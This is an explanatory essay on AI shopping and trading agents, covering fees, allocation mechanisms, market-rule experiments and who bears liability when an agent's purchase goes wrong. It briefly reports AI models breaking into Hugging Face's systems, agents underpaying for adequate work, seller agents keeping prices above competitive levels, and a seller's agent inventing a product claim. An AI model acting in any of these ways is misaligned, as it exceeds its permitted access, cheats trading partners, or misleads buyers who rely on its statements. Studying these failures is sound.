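The simplest answer to a flood of requests is to charge for each one, so that people pay for the burden they place on others. In the job example, a $19 fee would raise the cost of an application from $1 to $20 and reduce the number worth sending to 50. The applicants would still spend a total of $1,000, but $950 of it would go to the employer or the job site instead of into time spent writing letters. Shahidi and colleagues mention a charge for each social media post and Cloudflare's system for charging crawlers by the page.

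A fee also keeps out people who badly want the job but have little money. A refundable deposit is often fairer. Suppose a restaurant takes $20 for each reservation and returns it when the diner arrives. An agent that reserves 40 tables and uses only one then loses $780.

A limit on requests is the same for rich and poor. A job site might allow each person ten open applications, so that applying would again show real interest. But the limit has to apply to people, not accounts, or anyone with fifty accounts could have 500 applications open at once. That requires some way to tell people apart, such as the anonymous tokens described earlier.

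An allocator deals with crowding more directly. One well-known method, deferred acceptance, dates from 1962. For the 100 pushchair buyers, it would work like this:

1. Each agent gives the allocator a ranking of the sellers. All 100 put the first seller on top.
2. The allocator sends all 100 requests to the first seller, which provisionally keeps 50, chosen by lot.
3. The other 50 requests go to the second seller, which has room for all of them.
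4. Nobody is left without a pushchair, so the provisional choices become final.

With more sellers, the rounds continue until no rejected agent has anyone left to ask. Buyers can't gain by misstating their preferences, so their agents can report them truthfully.

This method works for jobs too, but few people could rank a thousand employers. Shahidi and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model ranked tasks based on a person's short description of the work they liked. Its rankings of many tasks were more accurate than people's own rankings of a few. Agents could replace a thousand applications with one ranked list, but employers and applicants would all have to use the same allocator, which would give whoever ran it a great deal of information and power.

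### Which market rules help

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested rules against cheating. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two, so they had to barter. An agent could accept an offer, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. The agents could always talk to one another. Over 200 rounds, the researchers gradually added 16 programs that always cheated.

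| Rule added to the market | Average honest agent's total gain |
|---|---|
| A neutral mediator carries out trades on request | 1,556 |
| Agents can drop trading partners and find new ones | 1,352 |
| An automatic regulator fines and suspends cheats | 1,288 |
| None (talk only) | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts with penalties | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| A judge hears complaints for a fee | 852 |
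| Agents can pay to punish others | 685 |

More than half of the rules left honest agents worse off than talk alone did. Contracts took so many steps to propose, review and sign that the agents made only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 without any added rule. Punishing a cheat helps everyone, but the agent that does it has to pay, so each agent was better off leaving it to the others.

Ng and Shen ran each rule only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The mediator led by a wide margin, but unlike any real mediator, it charged nothing and never failed, because the simulation itself moved the goods. A real marketplace can hold the buyer's money until the pushchair arrives, but it can't guarantee that the wheels are sound.

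In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) studied agents that hire one another for real tasks, such as editing documents and analysing data. The 25 agents ran on five models and had different skills. Whoever posted a task chose among the bids, inspected the finished work, and could then withhold up to half the agreed price.

When agents traded, each completed task produced 1.58 times as much value, after computing costs, as when they did their own tasks. But the agents paid less than they had agreed for 14% of the adequate work. They recognised excellent work and obvious failures but judged anything in between poorly, and the rules let them keep whatever they didn't pay. An independent judge of quality might do better, though Liu and colleagues didn't report a test of one.

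Some changes that sound sensible had bad effects. When the researchers told agents which family of models their trading partners belonged to, trade between families fell sharply, and neither the quality of the work nor agents' earnings improved. The case for agents to identify themselves still holds, because a marketplace can learn who runs an agent without telling other agents which model it uses. Replacing unsuccessful agents six times as fast lowered both quality and earnings.

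Telling agents to behave better didn't achieve much. In Diagon, instructions to be honest or collaborative didn't consistently reduce underpayment. In Garra's pricing experiment, a warning in the sellers' instructions lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. A simulated regulator brought prices close to that level by deducting expected damages from the sellers' profits, with larger deductions for larger overcharges. The strongest remedy tested was an active new competitor, which pushed prices below the competitive benchmark for the enlarged market. If this holds outside the simulation, marketplaces may protect buyers better by making it easy for new sellers to join than by telling existing sellers' agents not to collude.

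## Who answers when an agent's action goes wrong

Even a well-run marketplace lets some bad purchases through. Suppose the buyer has told the agent that the pushchair is for a newborn. The agent finds one for $145, including delivery, and asks the seller's agent whether a newborn can use it. The seller has never discussed this with anyone, but its agent replies that the pushchair is "suitable from birth" and that the sale is non-refundable. The buyer's agent accepts. When the pushchair arrives, its seat doesn't lie flat.

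The purchase was within the budget, and every signature on the mandate was valid. Neither the buyer nor the seller saw the false statement before the payment went through.

### Four meanings of accountability

People who want agents to be "accountable" may want any of four things:

| Meaning | After the pushchair arrives |
|---|---|
| Tracing the act | Finding out which agent accepted the offer, and for whom |
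| Explaining it | Finding out why one agent wrote "suitable from birth" and the other relied on it |
| Making someone pay | Getting the buyer's $145 back |
| Preventing a repeat | Changing an agent or a rule so that the next parent doesn't make the same purchase |

It's possible to achieve one of these without the others. A bank can refund the buyer without finding out what happened, and the seller's agent may then make the same claim to someone else. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, outsiders soon had a detailed account of how the models got in. But Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports a general view that nobody had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, partly because the law requires intentional access and no human had decided to break in.

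### Why agency law fits badly

If the buyer had hired a human shopper, the law of agency would usually give whoever bore the loss a claim against the shopper. The shopper would owe the buyer obedience, care and loyalty. If the shopper ignored instructions, the buyer might still have to pay the seller, because the buyer had made it look as if the shopper had authority, but could claim the loss from the shopper. If the buyer didn't have to pay, the seller could usually claim from the shopper.

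An AI agent can't take the shopper's place. It has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it, and it has no property or legal duties of its own. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law therefore treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly when it held that Comet's user, rather than its assistant, accesses Amazon.

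Comparing the agent to a tool is also awkward because people usually control their tools. A Muse user writes a sentence or two of instructions, while Meta chooses the model, sets its other instructions and can change both overnight. If the law treats the agent purely as the user's tool, the user bears the loss first, despite having the least control over the agent's behaviour.

Some lawyers have suggested giving AI systems legal personality, an option that the Law Commission of England and Wales raised in a 2025 discussion paper. The buyer could then sue the agent, but would have no money to collect unless the law also made a company fund it. Making that company directly liable would be simpler. Legal personality could also let a company avoid liability by leaving its riskiest business to an agent with no assets.

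### Whose contract is it?

American law has had rules for contracts between machines for more than 25 years. Anthropic therefore goes too far when it concludes from Project Deal that legal frameworks for AI agents acting for people "simply don't exist yet", as quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*.

The main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), a model for state laws from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Section 9 attributes an electronic agent's acts to the person who uses it. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The drafters assumed that such agents could act only within their programming, but they foresaw programs that learn from experience and expected courts to adapt the definition of "electronic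 agent" if these appeared.

Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that every state except New York has adopted UETA. The postcode in the pushchair search, 10027, is in Manhattan, so the buyer would have to look to New York law and the federal E-SIGN Act. That Act also recognises contracts made by electronic agents, provided that the agent's act is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

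UETA's rule on errors gives the buyer little help. Suppose a person dealing with a shop's automated checkout orders ten pushchairs instead of one. Under section 10, that person can cancel if:

- the checkout gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error
- the person promptly reports it
- the person follows reasonable instructions for returning the goods
- the person hasn't used or benefited from them

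But the drafters' comments limit this rule to a human being's own mistakes. They class a mistake by an electronic agent as a "system error" and leave it to the ordinary law of mistake. This was sensible in 1999, because the rule protected people from businesses' machines, but now people can lose that protection by using their own agent.

Another part of section 10 could make mandates more useful. If both sides agree to use a procedure for detecting errors and one side skips it, the other can cancel a mistake the procedure would have caught. A shop that agreed to check mandates but didn't might therefore lose a sale. The rule wouldn't help with the pushchair, because the mandate had no field for a flat seat.

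The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a newer model, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in July 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. According to the text and guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), the two sides can agree in advance on how to attribute automated acts. Otherwise, the law attributes an act to the person who uses the system for that purpose. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the act. That person can't escape attribution just because the result was unexpected.

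An optional article softens this by preventing the seller from relying on the purchase if the buyer couldn't reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer didn't expect it. A parent could fairly say that nobody expects an agent to buy a newborn a seat that doesn't lie flat. But only the seller's agent had heard about the newborn, and it is unclear whether the seller "knows" what its agent read. UNCITRAL considered a rule for determining a person's state of mind when a machine acts, but left the question to judges.

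Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* reports a deeper objection from the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, that vague instructions to an algorithm don't show enough intent to support a contractual promise. An instruction like "Find me a good pushchair" is vague, but in contract law courts mostly judge intent by what the other side could reasonably understand, and a seller who receives an acceptance and a payment can reasonably conclude that someone wants the goods. If buyers could cancel whenever their instructions had been vague, few sellers would deal with agents.

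UNCITRAL stresses that attributing an agent's action to someone doesn't by itself make that person liable. A court that attributes a selling agent's false statement to the seller and a buying agent's acceptance to the buyer still has to decide who bears the loss.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known decision on what an automated system says to a customer involved a chatbot, a much simpler program than an AI agent. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It suggested that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the discount afterwards. Another page on the site correctly stated that this wasn't possible, and the airline refused the refund.

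In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled for Moffatt against Air Canada. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed customers a duty of care, that it carelessly gave false information, and that relying on this information caused a loss (Sookman, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*). The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's site against another. It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

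The tribunal understood Air Canada to argue that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the website. Under the same reasoning, the seller would not be able to blame its agent for the claim "suitable from birth".

The decision is a weak precedent, though. The tribunal handles small claims. Daly (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, points out that an employee represented the airline because the tribunal's rules generally exclude lawyers. Air Canada referred to contract terms that might have protected it but never supplied them. Sookman cites a report that the airline hadn't used AI to build the chatbot.

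Sookman adds that Air Canada offered no evidence of how it had trained or tested the system. A company that had tested its agent thoroughly might persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care. A customer who received false information from the agent would then lose a negligence claim, even though the company was responsible for the agent.

### Newer rules for businesses

Regulators have mostly applied existing law to AI agents. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) advises businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company supplied it. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The guidance largely settles who is responsible when a shop's agent misdescribes a pushchair, but it is much less useful when the agent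 belongs to a private individual.

The regulator's companion paper, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), discusses a service that shops for its customers and switches their suppliers. It lists safeguards including audit logs and clear liability if the agent acts outside a customer's instructions, but doesn't specify who should bear the loss.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The person suing still has to prove their case.

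The European Union may go further. On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices and add nearly twenty obligations, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Chargeflow, which handles payment disputes for shops, reports that Article 26 covers consumer contracts made by AI agents. It would require control settings for consumers and disclosure of conflicts of interest, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions.

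Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it leaves too much of the work to users. A control setting protects only those who find it, understand it and choose well. The experiments on approval requests support this objection.

### Disputing the payment

The buyer will probably contact the bank before a lawyer. Card networks let customers dispute goods that don't match their description, so the buyer can complain about the seat without mentioning that an agent bought the pushchair.

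The case is harder when the seller's agent described the seat accurately and the buyer's agent bought the pushchair anyway. The goods match their description, so the buyer would have to argue that the payment was unauthorised. Winning that argument could save the buyer a lot of money. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that American law typically limits a customer's loss from unauthorised payments to $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card, if the customer gives the bank adequate notice.

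A customer who argues that a payment was unauthorised because the agent exceeded its instructions would probably fail. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law presumes that a debit payment is authorised if the customer gave the agent the credentials, even when the agent goes beyond what the customer intended. For credit cards, it is enough that whoever started the payment had apparent authority, which arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions.

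Neither rule was written with software in mind. Regulation E, which governs debit payments, defines an unauthorised transfer as one started by a "person" other than the consumer, and an AI agent isn't a person. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* treats this as a gap in consumer protection. CBA, a trade group for American consumer banks, also concludes that it is uncertain how the existing rules apply to agents.

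Payment companies are setting their own rules on who is liable, and the rules differ. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* reports that Visa's rules of October 2026 make the cardholder responsible for what a registered agent provider does, but create no special procedure for disputes. American Express has promised to cover mistaken purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. The same mistake could cost one buyer $145 and another nothing, depending on which card the agent used.

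A disputed purchase can hurt a shop even if someone later reimburses it. According to Chargeflow, each dispute still counts towards the ratios that card networks use to identify troublesome merchants. Chargeflow has an interest in worrying shops about this, but shops do have a reason to avoid disputes, and one that can't tell whether an agent understood its customer may prefer to turn the agent away.

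### Who should pay for the pushchair?

The buyer could be held responsible because they chose to delegate, benefit from the time saved and could have demanded to see the listing first. Holding buyers to their agents' purchases also lets sellers ship goods without investigating what each customer wanted. But the buyer gave the one instruction that mattered, and has no way to inspect or repair the agent. Buyers who had to check every listing to avoid liability would also have little reason to delegate.

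**The developer of the buyer's agent** can often prevent mistakes most cheaply. Suppose one purchase in 1,000 goes wrong like this and costs $145, so the average loss is 14.5 cents per purchase. A buyer whose time is worth $30 an hour would spend $1 of it checking each listing for two minutes. If the developer can add a check of the manufacturer's age guidance for 2 cents per purchase, and it catches half of the mistakes, it prevents about 7 cents of loss. A developer that has to pay for mistakes therefore has a reason to add the check.

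But this developer's agent asked the right question and received a false answer. If developers had to refund every disappointing purchase, they would be paying for other people's dishonesty and for products that weren't to their customers' taste. They would pass on the cost, or protect themselves by having the agent ask for approval at every step. Many would also try to exclude liability in their terms of service.

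The false statement came from the seller's side, and the seller has the $145. In American law, a description that forms part of the bargain creates a warranty that the goods will match it, whether or not the seller is a business. Calling a sale "non-refundable" doesn't excuse the seller from delivering goods that match the description. If the seller were a business in the EU or the UK, the buyer could also generally return an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason.

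An honest private seller never made the claim and had no reason to expect it, so negligence would be hard to prove. But a refund doesn't require negligence, and it isn't a punishment, since the seller gets the pushchair back and can sell it to someone with a toddler. The seller has a stronger objection to paying extra, for instance for delivery both ways or for a replacement at short notice.

The marketplace can hold the buyer's money until the pushchair arrives, and it is easier to find than a seller who stops answering. It could also require sellers to fill in the minimum age themselves. But it didn't write the description, and American law generally protects websites from liability for what others post. Making it pay for every false statement would raise its fees and give it another reason to exclude outside agents. Its defence is much weaker if it supplied the seller's agent, because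 the statement then came from its own product.

In a fair result, the seller would first refund the $145 and take the pushchair back. The company behind the seller's agent should pay the extra costs, because its product invented the claim. The developer of the buyer's agent should pay only if the agent ignored a recorded instruction, such as "ask me before accepting a non-refundable sale". The marketplace should refund the buyer if it released the money before delivery and the seller has disappeared.

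This division works for a wrong seat. If a child were hurt, the loss would be far larger than the price, and a refund from the seller would not cover it. Each additional agent in a delegation chain also adds a company that can blame the ones next to it.

### What evidence would settle it

That division depends on facts that the buyer can't establish alone. Gong lists the information a market needs about an agent's transaction: who authorised it, under what mandate, who the counterparty was, whether that party delivered, and how to reconstruct the events.

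In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues propose building shared systems around agents to answer such questions, instead of relying only on better-behaved models. They compare these systems to HTTPS, the protocol that secures connections to websites. An agent ID would identify a particular agent and carry information about it. Identity binding would link the agent, or its actions, to a person or company that can be held legally accountable. Certification would support claims about how the agent behaves. They also propose channels for reporting incidents and ways to cancel or undo an agent's actions, called rollbacks.

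| Question about the pushchair | Useful record | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Did the buyer allow the purchase? | Signed mandate | Whether the buyer understood what the list of items meant |
| Who claimed it was "suitable from birth"? | Signed messages between the agents | Whether the seller supplied the claim or the agent invented it |
| Where did the claim come from? | The seller's instructions to the agent | Why the model added to them |
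| Which company is responsible for the agent? | Agent ID linked to a legal identity | Whether that company was careless |

Agents can keep a shared log without storing it in one database. Each agent signs every message it sends and includes a hash of the message before it, and both sides keep a copy. If the seller later changes "suitable from birth" to "suitable from six months", the hashes no longer match. But an intact log proves only what the agents wrote, and a description with a valid signature can still be false.

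A log alone can't explain the agent's decision. Rerunning the purchase with one fact changed, as in the pricing experiment by Fish and colleagues, would be better evidence than the model's own explanation. If the agent bought the pushchair in 92 of 100 reruns with the false statement and in 6 of 100 without it, the statement almost certainly caused the purchase. This test works only if the developer has kept the same model, instructions and listing, and few users could make a developer run it without a court order.

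Payment disputes don't yet make good use of such records. Consumer Reports describes Visa's plan to log agents' actions so that disputes can be decided by what the user explicitly approved. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* finds that Visa requires order confirmations to be kept for 120 days. But it also finds that the card networks' public dispute guides have no field for the contents of a signed mandate and no category for how an agent interpreted its limits.

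A full record of this errand is a considerable privacy risk. It contains the buyer's address, the birth of a child, a spending limit and perhaps private messages that the agent read. Thieves, advertisers and opposing lawyers could all use it. The developer, which may be the company the buyer wants to sue, usually holds the most detailed log.

Most of this information can stay private until there is a dispute. Each company could see a different ID for the buyer, as under the Personal Agent Protocol, and an independent body could link that ID to a name if it received a valid complaint. The buyer could disclose the messages about the seat without disclosing the $150 limit. The log should expire soon after the deadline for disputes, and buyers should receive their own copy.

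Preventing a repeat takes a different kind of record, one that collects complaints about the same agent. A single complaint that an agent invented age guidance for a child seat looks like bad luck, but four hundred of them point to a fault. Each incident report needs the model version, the instruction, the action and the loss, but not the buyer's name.

### A duty of loyalty, strict liability and insurance

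A legal duty of loyalty would make the company behind an agent the user's fiduciary. The main advantage is that a fiduciary usually has to hand over what it gains by being disloyal, even if the user can't prove a loss. In the earlier example, the agent's maker would owe the buyer the $5.50 commission it earned by choosing a more expensive pushchair. That is too little to justify a lawsuit by one buyer, but a regulator could recover it for a million customers at once.

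The duty of loyalty wouldn't have helped with the misdescribed pushchair, where the buyer's agent was loyal but mistaken. A general duty is also hard to enforce while loyalty remains undefined. A narrower ban on taking money from sellers for purchases the agent decides would be easier to check. It would also protect buyers better than the disclosure proposed in the Digital Fairness Act, because few people would read the disclosure.

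Under strict liability, a company pays for harm even if no one proves it was careless. This suits cases where the evidence is inside a model the injured person can't examine. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. But it covers only injury, damage to other property and lost data, so it might help if a defective agent caused a child's injury, but it wouldn't entitle a buyer to a refund for a disappointing pushchair. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims involving AI.

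Extending strict liability to every bad purchase would be a mistake, for the same reasons that protect the developer of the buyer's agent. A more attractive, limited version would require an operator to refund the price if its agent breaks a recorded instruction, even if the operator was careful. This rule would be easy to apply and would give developers a reason to record instructions clearly. It would need an exception for people who run open-source agents for themselves, because they are their own operators.

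Compulsory insurance helps when the company responsible can't pay. In 2020 the European Parliament called for operators of high-risk AI systems to carry it and to face strict liability, but the plan never became law. Refunds and card disputes already provide most of the protection needed for ordinary shopping. American Express's promise is in effect voluntary insurance, and other networks may match it to compete. Compulsory cover makes more sense for agents that move large sums or can cause injury, especially when a small company runs them.

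Insurers would also have to plan for many mistakes happening at once. If an agent makes a million purchases a day and one in 1,000 goes wrong at a cost of $145, claims come to $145,000 a day, which a premium of about 15 cents per purchase would cover. If an update raised the failure rate to one in ten, claims would reach $14.5 million a day until somebody noticed. An insurer would therefore want to test updates before they reached customers and be able to demand their withdrawal. These powers might prevent more bad purchases than the payouts would.
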